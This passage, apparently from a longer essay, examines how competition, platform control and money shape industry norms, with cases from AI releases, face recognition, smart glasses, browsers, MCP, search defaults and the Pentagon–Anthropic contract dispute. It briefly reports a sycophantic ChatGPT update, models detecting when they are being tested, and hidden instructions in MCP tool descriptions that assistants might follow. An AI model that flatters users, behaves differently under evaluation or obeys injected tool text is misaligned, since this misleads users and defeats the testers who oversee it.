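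Later that month, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had made the wrong decision. OpenAI's account gives little reason to blame rivals for this. As with the smog checks, customers liked something that was bad for them or for others, and a company without competitors could have made the same mistake.

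Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. Competition may have hurried the release, but it doesn't explain why a company that had finished its tests could not publish the results. A late report also doesn't mean that a company skipped tests, although outsiders can't easily tell whether it did until the report appears.

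The incentive to hurry has since grown. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at enormous valuations, which they could justify only by releasing better and better models. They also had to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Critics told Mills that these incentives would always outweigh safety. That is a prediction, and the article doesn't identify any test that a company cut short.

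Developers have also taken more care at times, despite the competition. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic also chose to withhold its Mythos model. These examples don't prove that the companies took enough care, but they show that competition does not always drive firms to the lowest possible standard.

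### Who pays for a failure, and how soon it shows

Competition does the most damage when a failure harms others rather than the firm that caused it, and nobody can quickly trace the failure to that firm. The table compares the main cases on these two points.

| Case | Who bears most of the cost | How soon a failure shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Later researchers | Often years later | Competition lowered quality |
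| Smog checks | People who breathe the air | Gradually, and hard to trace to one garage | Competition made garages lenient |
| Brake checks | Largely the driver | When the brakes fail | Competition made stations lenient, but accidents did not measurably rise |
| Self-driving cars | People on the road, then the company | At once | Two firms left after accidents |
| Chatbot blunders | Largely the company | Within days | Companies made quick corrections |

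Timing matters because a firm may gain from rushing long before it suffers from the damage. A garage that overlooks a car's extra smoke keeps a grateful customer today, while the smoke may harm someone's lungs over many years. But a quick, visible failure is not enough to make a firm careful if the firm doesn't suffer as a result. Meta openly said what ending fact-checking would do and still expected to keep its users.

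The same AI company may therefore be careful about some risks and careless about others. If a chatbot insults a journalist, the company is embarrassed by the next morning and has a strong reason to fix it. If a model could help someone make a weapon, years might pass before anyone tried, and most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Testing is supposed to reveal such dangers early, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer that cut these tests might see nothing go wrong for a long time, and its rivals could easily conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

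## How one firm's practice becomes the norm

When a company decides a test is unnecessary because its rival skipped it, the rival's practice has started to spread. The fourth premise of the argument about platforms is the stronger claim that whatever the winner does becomes the norm. A firm's practice can spread in five main ways, some of which require much more power than others.

### Five routes

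A firm can spread a practice among its own users through default settings. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, warned buyers of Meta's smart glasses that their photos and videos go into the company's phone app automatically unless they change the setting. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that Meta had changed its privacy policy so that its assistant can use the camera unless the wearer turns this off. Many wearers probably keep both defaults without having chosen them.

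A firm that controls access to a platform can impose a practice on other firms. Until April 2021, iPhones gave apps an identifier that helped advertisers track owners across apps, unless the owner turned the identifier off. Apple then required apps to ask permission for this tracking, and most owners refused. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in sales in 2022, but it had to comply or lose its place in the App Store.

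A protocol is a technical standard for exchanging information, and whatever its designers leave out is hard to add later. Email's basic protocol, from 1982, let senders put any address in the "from" line. Engineers devised checks against forged addresses in the 2000s, but many senders did not use them until Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to do so in 2024.

Rivals may also copy a practice without being forced to. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game tended to copy unsafe moves, but firms also copy safeguards. Signal, a messaging app run by a small nonprofit, encrypts messages so that even Signal can't read them. WhatsApp extended the same method to all its users' messages in 2016, and Facebook Messenger made it the default for personal chats in 2023.

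Finally, the public can get used to a practice. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined groups to protest that the site was showing their activity to all their friends. Facebook added some privacy controls but kept the feed, and people now expect one on any social network. But people don't always get used to a practice. Many disliked Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. Some bars banned it, and Google stopped selling it to the public in 2015.

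Money can help a firm along some of these routes, as when a search company pays to be a browser's default. A law can later fix in place a practice that spread by any of them.

### Face recognition: the large firms hold back

In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a tool for recognizing people's faces with a phone and decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had ever built and then withheld. Google later used face recognition to help people sort their own photos, but held back its use for identifying strangers.

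Google extended this policy to Glass in 2013, after a start-up offered developers face recognition software for the glasses and members of Congress asked about privacy. It said it would not approve any face recognition apps for Glass until it had strong privacy protections in place. A small company, FacialNetwork, still promoted NameTag, a Glass app for identifying strangers, but Google's rule kept the app out of the official store.

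The journalist Kashmir Hill later reported that in 2017 a Facebook engineer had shown colleagues a phone mounted on a hat that spoke the names of the people in front of it. Facebook held back too, and never released the device.

Clearview AI, a start-up founded that year, did not need permission from either company. By then researchers had published methods that a small team could build on, and the photos were already online. Clearview copied about three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, and sold police a tool that compared a stranger's face with all of them. Hill exposed the company in The New York Times in January 2020. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year. Hill also found that the app contained code for pairing it with augmented-reality glasses.

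Google and Facebook then demanded that Clearview stop copying photos from their sites, and Apple suspended Clearview's developer account for distributing an iPhone app outside the App Store. But Clearview already had the photos, and police could use the service through a web browser.

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its face recognition service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law regulating it. Police still bought face recognition from other companies. One of them, Clearview, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police and that its database had grown to 30 billion photos.

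The stronger firms' restraint did not constrain weaker ones, because a police department needs only one willing seller. Suppose ten firms could build such a tool, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016 as the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even when they all mean well. Clearview also had a commercial motive, which makes the problem worse.

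The large firms' restraint still made a difference to the public. Clearview sold mainly to police, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell database access to most private buyers in the United States. If Google had released its tool in 2011, anyone with a phone might have been able to identify a stranger on the bus.

That protection has since weakened. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* describes how two Harvard students streamed images from Meta's glasses in 2024 and ran the faces through PimEyes, a public face search engine. Their system returned strangers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Meta replied that the same software could work with almost any camera. That is true, but people are more likely to notice a phone pointed at them than a pair of ordinary-looking glasses.

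### Meta's NameTag

In 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's photo-tagging system and delete more than a billion faceprints, the data a computer uses to recognize faces. Because of the system, Meta paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion.

By January 2026, however, Meta was adding face-recognition code to the phone app that its glasses need for key features. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed the code, and two outside researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis. Meta gave the feature the same name as the old Glass app, NameTag, and had not switched it on. If it had, the app would have turned each face the glasses captured into a faceprint, compared it with others stored on the phone, and told the wearer about any match. It would have saved unrecognized faces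 in a folder marked "pending". People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times.

According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had reportedly considered limiting the facial recognition feature to people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, but had also considered a version with a wider reach. A tool that reminds someone of an acquaintance's name would help people who are bad with faces, and it is much less dangerous than one that names strangers.

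Part of the plan was already public. In February The New York Times had published an internal memo that proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when Meta expected its critics to be busy with other things. In April more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta drop the feature. *Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta’s smart glasses contain code* (Mehrotra and Cameron, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product, we do not." The spokesperson was defending Meta's restraint, but Meta could later cite the same fact as a reason to release the feature. A small, careless firm can therefore influence a large one even without taking any of its customers.

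WIRED published its report on 4 June. The next day Meta released a version of the app with all but a few fragments of the face recognition system removed. Meta's head of communications called the feature "purely exploratory", according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), and the company did not answer WIRED's questions about why it had removed the code. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted the removal. Quintin and Alajaji of EFF celebrated the removal in *VICTORY* (2026) but added that Meta would not say whether NameTag might return. Biometric Update also notes reports that Meta still had a license for an outside supplier's face recognition technology.

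### The recording light

A small light that warns bystanders of recording has become an industry custom on smart glasses. Snap's Spectacles had a ring of lights in 2016, and Meta has put a light on its glasses since 2021. Covering the light on the second generation of Meta's glasses disables the camera. Some owners then found ways to disable the light, so in July 2026 Meta (2026) announced an update that turns off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light.

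Rivals have followed. Samsung's glasses, announced for autumn 2026, also stop recording when the wearer blocks the light. They stop when the wearer takes them off too, so nobody can leave them filming on a table, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (2026). Google has also promised to detect tampering, but eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it had not confirmed that its glasses would then turn off the camera. Meta was far ahead in this market in early 2026, when two of its Chinese rivals, RayNeo and Xiaomi, each had little more than 3% of global sales, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Takes On Meta With Gemini-Powered Smart Glasses*. This looks like a modest race to the top, with Meta in the lead.

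But the leader also decided what the light means. Meta's light blinks when the glasses capture something "for your gallery", meaning a photo or video the wearer can keep. It stays off when the assistant only analyzes what the camera sees. *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) criticized this gap in September. Google's rule is similar: a product lead said the light should come on when the wearer can review the captured material later. Samsung's light comes on for photos, videos and video calls (SamMobile, 2026). If this remains the custom, bystanders may learn that a dark light means the camera is off, even though the glasses may be analyzing them.

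The gap could soon matter more. In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that wearers could later ask what they had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (2026) adds that executives had discussed leaving the light off while the feature runs, though Meta would not store the raw recordings and its plans could change. Meta said it doesn't comment on prototypes and that bystanders as well as wearers need to love its glasses. Existing glasses might get the feature through a software update, according to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). That could change what the light on those glasses means.

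It's too early to say whether the public will get used to this. Meta says that millions of people use its glasses every day. But Fortune (2026) reports that they have been nicknamed "pervert glasses", and *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) describes owners reacting to the hostility. In September Meta announced its first glasses without a camera. They cost $349, while the new model with a camera costs $449 (*Meta Connect 2026*, 2026), so Meta may be responding to the backlash or simply offering a cheaper product.

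### Web browsers and Google's revenue

About two thirds of web browsing takes place in Google's Chrome, so Google can set norms for websites it doesn't own. It has used this power very differently depending on the practice.

Google successfully pushed websites to adopt encryption. On an unencrypted connection, anyone between a reader and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read or alter the page. In 2014 Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. In 2017 Chrome started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. The warnings gave website owners a reason to encrypt, because they didn't want to frighten visitors away. By Google's figures, the encrypted share of pages loaded in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by 2020.

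Google had help from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service backed by Mozilla and EFF among others. A website needs a digital certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and certificates often cost money until Let's Encrypt began issuing them free in 2015. But Google could punish certificate sellers that fell short. After it found that Symantec, one of the largest, had issued some certificates improperly, it announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business that year.

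Encryption did little harm to Google. It hides a page's contents from the internet provider, but Google's advertising code runs on the page itself and still records the visit. Encryption also protected Google's business from companies that carry traffic between users and websites. Verizon, for instance, had been adding a tracking code to its customers' unencrypted traffic.

Do Not Track would have cost Google more, and it failed. It let a browser send each website a short request not to track the reader. Firefox offered it in 2011, but Chrome did not add it until late 2012. Websites were free to ignore the request, and Google told Chrome users that most sites, including its own, did not change their behavior when they received it.

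Microsoft tried to make the Do Not Track request the norm by turning it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers refused to honor it, arguing that a default did not express the user's choice. The group writing the standard disbanded in 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use the request to help tell one browser from another.

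Google's revenue can't be the whole explanation, since hundreds of other advertising companies also ignored Do Not Track requests. The requests also couldn't be enforced. Chrome could scare visitors away from an unencrypted site, but no browser could see what a website did with a reader's data after receiving a request.

A browser can, however, block third-party cookies by itself. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognize it later. A third-party cookie belongs to another company whose ad or code is on the page, and that company can use it to track a reader from site to site. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies from March 2020. Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change several times, dropped it in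 July 2024, and in April 2025 also dropped a plan to ask users whether to allow the cookies.

Google had a financial reason to hesitate before disabling third-party cookies. In 2024, it earned about $30 billion of its about $265 billion in advertising revenue by placing ads on other companies' websites and apps. In a 2019 experiment, Google disabled third-party cookies for some of large publishers' readers and found that the publishers' ad revenue from those readers fell by 52% on average.

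Yet blocking third-party cookies might also have strengthened Google. Search ads don't depend on them, and Google has plenty of data from its own services, so smaller advertising firms might have lost more. Because of this risk, the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, opened an investigation in 2021 and then supervised Google's plans for replacing the cookies. Apple and Mozilla, which have smaller shares of the browser market, blocked them without a regulator objecting. Google's larger share meant its decision would affect more of the industry, but the regulatory scrutiny it drew also made that decision harder to carry out.

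Apple, which sells devices, and Mozilla lost little advertising revenue by blocking tracking cookies. Their stricter practice protected their users but didn't become the norm for the web, because advertisers could still track people who used Chrome.

### Did Facebook lower its standards after it won?

A firm may use one practice while competing for a market and another after winning it. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), Dina Srinivasan, a lawyer who had worked in digital advertising, argued that Facebook did this with privacy.

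Facebook opened in 2004 to students with a university email address, while anyone could join its larger rival Myspace. In its early privacy policy, Facebook promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which told users' friends what the users had bought on other websites, but it retreated after protests and later shut the program down. In 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies, though a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. In 2012 most voters wanted to keep this system, but far fewer than 30% of users had voted, and Facebook abolished it.

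Srinivasan's main evidence is Facebook's reversal on tracking in 2014. Its "Like" buttons had spread across the web and let it see which pages its users visited, but the company had said that it did not use them to track people for advertising. In June 2014 it announced that it would use this browsing data to target ads. By then Myspace had collapsed, Facebook had bought Instagram and agreed to buy WhatsApp, and Google was about to close its social network, Orkut. Srinivasan argued that a monopolist normally raises its price, but that Facebook, which was free, took more of its users' data instead.

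Some of the dates don't fit Srinivasan's account. Facebook introduced both the News Feed and Beacon while Myspace was still larger, so having a strong rival did not stop it from testing how much its users would accept. Srinivasan can reply that Facebook gave up Beacon but kept the tracking it announced in 2014. But other things had changed by then. Facebook had gone public in 2012 and needed more advertising revenue, and advertisers had become much better at using browsing data.

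It is also unclear whether more competition would have protected privacy. Twitter, which had far less market power than Facebook, honored Do Not Track requests for several years but stopped in 2017. Companies that rely on advertising have a reason to collect data whether or not they dominate their market. Users may care less about privacy than they claim, or may not see what a company collects.

In November 2025 a US judge ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking, because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling concerned Meta's market power at the time of the case, so it doesn't settle whether Facebook faced enough competition in 2014.

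Srinivasan's evidence makes it plausible that losing its rivals removed one check on Facebook, but not that rivals alone would have restrained it. It also complicates the fourth premise. If Srinivasan is right, Facebook won partly by offering more privacy, so its good conduct while it was competing was a poor guide to the practices it later spread.

### A protocol from a smaller company

Large firms sometimes adopt a smaller rival's practice. In November 2024 Anthropic, then much smaller than Google and with fewer users than OpenAI, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets AI assistants connect to outside services such as calendars and databases. A shared protocol reduces the number of connectors needed to link 10 assistants to 100 services from 1,000 to 110, because each assistant and each service needs only one. Anthropic let anyone use MCP for free, and OpenAI and Google announced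 support for it within five months.

The first version had no standard way for an online service to check who was connecting to it. Anthropic added one in March 2025. A revision in June required assistants to specify which service each access token was for, so that a malicious service could not easily use the token elsewhere. Meanwhile, the security company Invariant Labs had shown that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the assistant would read and might follow without the user noticing.

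Better rules don't fix services that people have already built. In July 2025 another security company, Knostic, found almost 1,900 MCP servers exposed on the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them revealed their tools without requiring authentication.

Anthropic could not force its rivals to adopt MCP, and those rivals could have insisted on stronger security first. They adopted it because it was useful and already available, so an unfinished design spread widely. But wide adoption also gave many companies a reason to improve it. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

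### When strength decides and when one seller is enough

A strong firm sets the norm when others have to go through something it controls, such as a browser or an app store. Whether standards rise or fall then depends heavily on what the firm sells. Google pushed websites toward encryption, which did little harm to its business, but kept the third-party cookies that part of its revenue depended on. Strength matters less for a protocol, because a small firm's protocol can become the norm if it is useful and larger firms don't mind sharing it.

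The least careful entrant sets the norm when buyers need only one seller and that seller can reach them without a larger firm's help. It also helps if the people harmed aren't customers. Clearview met all three conditions, and the people in its photos had no say in whether police used it. But it set a norm mainly for police. Ordinary people did not come to expect that any stranger could identify them, partly because phone and glasses makers had not offered the feature.

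This difference matters for smart glasses, because their makers control the camera and decide which apps can use it. Meta could refuse to share the camera's images with any app that identifies strangers, much as Google refused to approve such apps for Glass. Meta would find it harder to stop a wearer from streaming video to a computer that identifies them, as the Harvard students did, unless it also restricted streaming, which many wearers want for harmless reasons.

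## What money buys: positions, contracts and rules

The last premise of the argument about platforms is that the strongest or richest firm wins, rather than the most careful one. A rich firm can pay for a place on someone else's product or buy the product outright. A large customer can use its budget to make suppliers accept its terms. Anyone with enough money can try to influence the rules. Some of these payments change a practice that other people have to live with, while others only change who owns something.

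### The price of a default

Google pays phone and browser makers to be their default search engine. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021, according to *USA v. GOOGLE (Decision-Opinion)*, a summary of the court's findings in the US antitrust case against the company. Apple receives the largest share, which AppleInsider puts at around $20 billion a year.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these deals were illegal. According to the California Lawyers Association, he found that Google had taken control of the main ways people reach a search engine, which kept rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo too small to compete.

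Google can outbid those rivals partly because it earns more from each search. Suppose the owners of one phone model would bring Google 100 a year in advertising but would bring a smaller rival only 60. Google offers the phone maker 36% of its revenue, the share it paid Apple for searches in Safari. The rival would have to give up 60% of its revenue to match that 36. If half the owners then switched back to Google, the rival would earn only 30 and couldn't match the offer even if it handed over all of it.

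Google won partly because it paid and partly because people preferred its search engine. An Apple executive testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing. In 2014 Yahoo outbid Google to become the default search engine in Firefox in the United States, but many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla ended the deal three years later.

Google's payments therefore did more to preserve a habit than to create one. They may still have affected how much care Google needed to take over search quality. Mehta's 2024 ruling cited a 2020 internal study that found Google could make its search results much worse without losing revenue. That doesn't show that Google did so, but a company that can do this has little financial reason to keep its users satisfied.

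In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals. The ban also covers its AI product, Gemini (Kahn and Oreskovic, 2025, *Judge rules Google must share some search data*). He limited default deals to one year so that rivals can bid again each year (iClarified, 2025, *Judge Preserves Apple's Multi-Billion Dollar Google Search Deal in Antitrust Ruling*). But he let Google keep paying its partners, because he thought banning payments would hurt those that depend on the money and expected AI companies to put pressure on Google anyway.

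Eugene Kimmelman, a former Justice Department antitrust official, objected that Judge Mehta had allowed the payments after identifying them as the central wrong. Annual auctions help a rival only if it can afford to win one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Mehta is prepared to reconsider banning the payments if competition doesn't recover.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that competition on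 the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

### Promises that came with acquisitions

Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders had promised an app without advertising, and one of them, Jan Koum, told users that nothing would change for them. Facebook told the European Commission, which had to approve the purchase, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically.

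In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to refuse the use of their data for ads. The European Commission found that matching WhatsApp and Facebook accounts had already been technically possible in 2014, when it approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1% of the purchase price, for giving misleading information, but left the approval in place.

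The purchase also changed a norm, because WhatsApp had about a billion users when its default changed. European privacy regulators objected to the data sharing, and Facebook paused its use of the data for advertising in Europe. But WhatsApp eventually dropped its promise about advertising too, and in 2025 it began showing ads in a part of the app separate from personal chats.

Facebook did something similar with Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, but later backed down. When Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion, the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, assured customers that they would not need to log in to Facebook every time they used a headset. In 2020 Facebook began requiring new users to have a Facebook account. Anyone whose account was suspended could then lose access to games they had paid for.

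Germany's competition authority opened an investigation that December. Customers complained too, and in 2021 Mark Zuckerberg promised to drop the requirement. Since August 2022, headset owners have needed only a separate Meta account, not a Facebook profile.

In both cases, buying the product also gave the buyer the power to break the founder's promise to customers. Such a promise doesn't bind the next owner unless someone can enforce it, and the effective pressure both times came from regulators and users.

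### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a large customer could make AI companies give up their own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already banned using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

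That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

The department held that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it argued that a company whose product is part of military systems can't also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

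On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

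Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

OpenAI reached a deal with the department the same day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that the contract protected its limits better than Anthropic's earlier one had, because OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff involved. It added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans on 2 March. It also asked the department to offer other companies the same terms and said that Anthropic should not be labeled a risk.

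Critics doubted that the contract secured OpenAI's limits. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The weapons clause depends on what existing rules require, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied to one concern by saying that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits.

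Google reportedly accepted looser terms in April. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). PYMNTS quotes a clause under which Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but adds that Google can't veto lawful decisions.

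By 1 May the department had agreements to use technology from eight companies on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The department has not published the contracts. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, along with the wider bans. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting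 of Anthropic* (2026), the majority feared that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model once the military was using it. A model can still refuse requests, and a commercial version of Claude had refused some from the CDC, the US public health agency, in 2025. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree.

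The department did make permission for all lawful uses the norm among its suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that only Anthropic had refused it. As with police and face recognition, one company's refusal could not stop a buyer that had other willing sellers. But Anthropic's limits may have influenced what its rivals asked for, since OpenAI presented its own contract as a stronger version of those limits.

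Money was only part of the pressure on Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. An ordinary bidder can only take its own money elsewhere, but the department also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers.

### A vote on a file format

A company that wants to change a rule may have to persuade only a few committees. In 2007 Microsoft asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve Office Open XML, the format Word uses for .docx files. ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Some governments were starting to require open standards, so Microsoft risked losing sales of Office.

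National standards bodies cast the votes. To pass, Microsoft's format needed support from two thirds of the countries participating fully in the work, and could be opposed by no more than a quarter of all the countries voting. It failed both tests in September 2007, when 17 of the 32 full participants voted yes and 18 of all 69 countries voted no.

In Sweden, a company could influence one of these votes cheaply. More than 20 companies, mostly Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted, each paying a fee of a few thousand dollars. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing help if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the offer one employee's mistake. The Swedish institute threw out the result, officially because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

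Microsoft's opponents, notably IBM, lobbied too. After months of argument and many changes to the text, the format passed in March 2008 with 24 of 32 full participants in favor, a net gain of seven countries since the earlier vote it had lost. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO rejected their appeals.

The vote changed the official standard more than everyday practice. Most offices already used Microsoft's software and would probably have used its format without ISO's approval. Approval also did not settle which format governments would choose. In 2014 the UK government chose OpenDocument for sharing editable documents, and by then Microsoft had added support for it to Office.

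### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their backers also spent heavily before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In August 2025, supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta set up its own political groups, aimed mainly at state elections.

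Anthropic funded the opposing side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, though Public First Action had other donors too.

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced a campaign against its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. The campaign did not stop the bill, which New York's governor signed the next month in a weaker form. Other lobbying may have done more than the campaign to weaken it.

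Helping a candidate win also doesn't necessarily change a rule. The new members of Congress don't take their seats until January 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether the money bought any votes on AI. Even a grateful winner will have only one of 435 votes in the House, and voters may turn against a candidate they see as the industry's choice.

### Meta's $88 billion

Meta has spent more than almost any other company trying to create a platform. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, of Reality Labs, Meta's division for headsets, glasses and virtual worlds.

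| Year | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |

The losses total about $88 billion, more than four times the price Facebook agreed to pay for WhatsApp. Wheeler had treated spending on this scale as a sign that companies would soon set the metaverse's norms.

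The money bought Meta the leading position in virtual reality headsets and helped pay for its smart glasses. But Horizon Worlds, the virtual world meant to attract the public, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, while Meta had originally hoped for 500,000 by then. In 2024 Meta offered its headset software to other manufacturers, which could have spread its practices across the industry, but it paused that program in December 2025. Early in 2026 it cut about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff and shifted Horizon Worlds' focus to phones.

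Meta could set whatever rules it liked for Horizon Worlds, but they applied to few people because the platform attracted few users. Meta's spending may still pay off through smart glasses, but the company has so far failed to set the norms for a successor to the internet.

### How many people had to agree

The successful bids needed few people to agree. Google could reach most phone owners through a handful of companies, and Facebook needed only WhatsApp's owners to sell. Microsoft had to win over a few more national committees. Meta's metaverse needed many millions of people to buy a headset and keep wearing it, and Meta could not pay them all to do that.

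The Defense Department had a different advantage as one large buyer facing several sellers, each aware that a rival might replace it. The sellers would have been in a stronger position if they had all insisted on the same limits, but any of them could gain by accepting the department's terms first. This resembles the headset example, except that the customer was asking for fewer restrictions.

Wealth is therefore a poor predictor of who sets a norm unless we also know whose agreement a firm must win with its money. It is also a poor predictor of how careful the firm that sets the norm will be. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp weakened one privacy promise, but the app still brought encryption to a billion people.

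A preinstalled place for an AI assistant may be the next position worth buying, because a few companies control what comes installed on most phones. So far, some of the money has gone from the phone maker to the AI supplier. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models to help power its assistant, Siri, and it reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for them. Apple kept control of the product users see, so it chooses many of the default settings.

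## Voluntary standards in older industries

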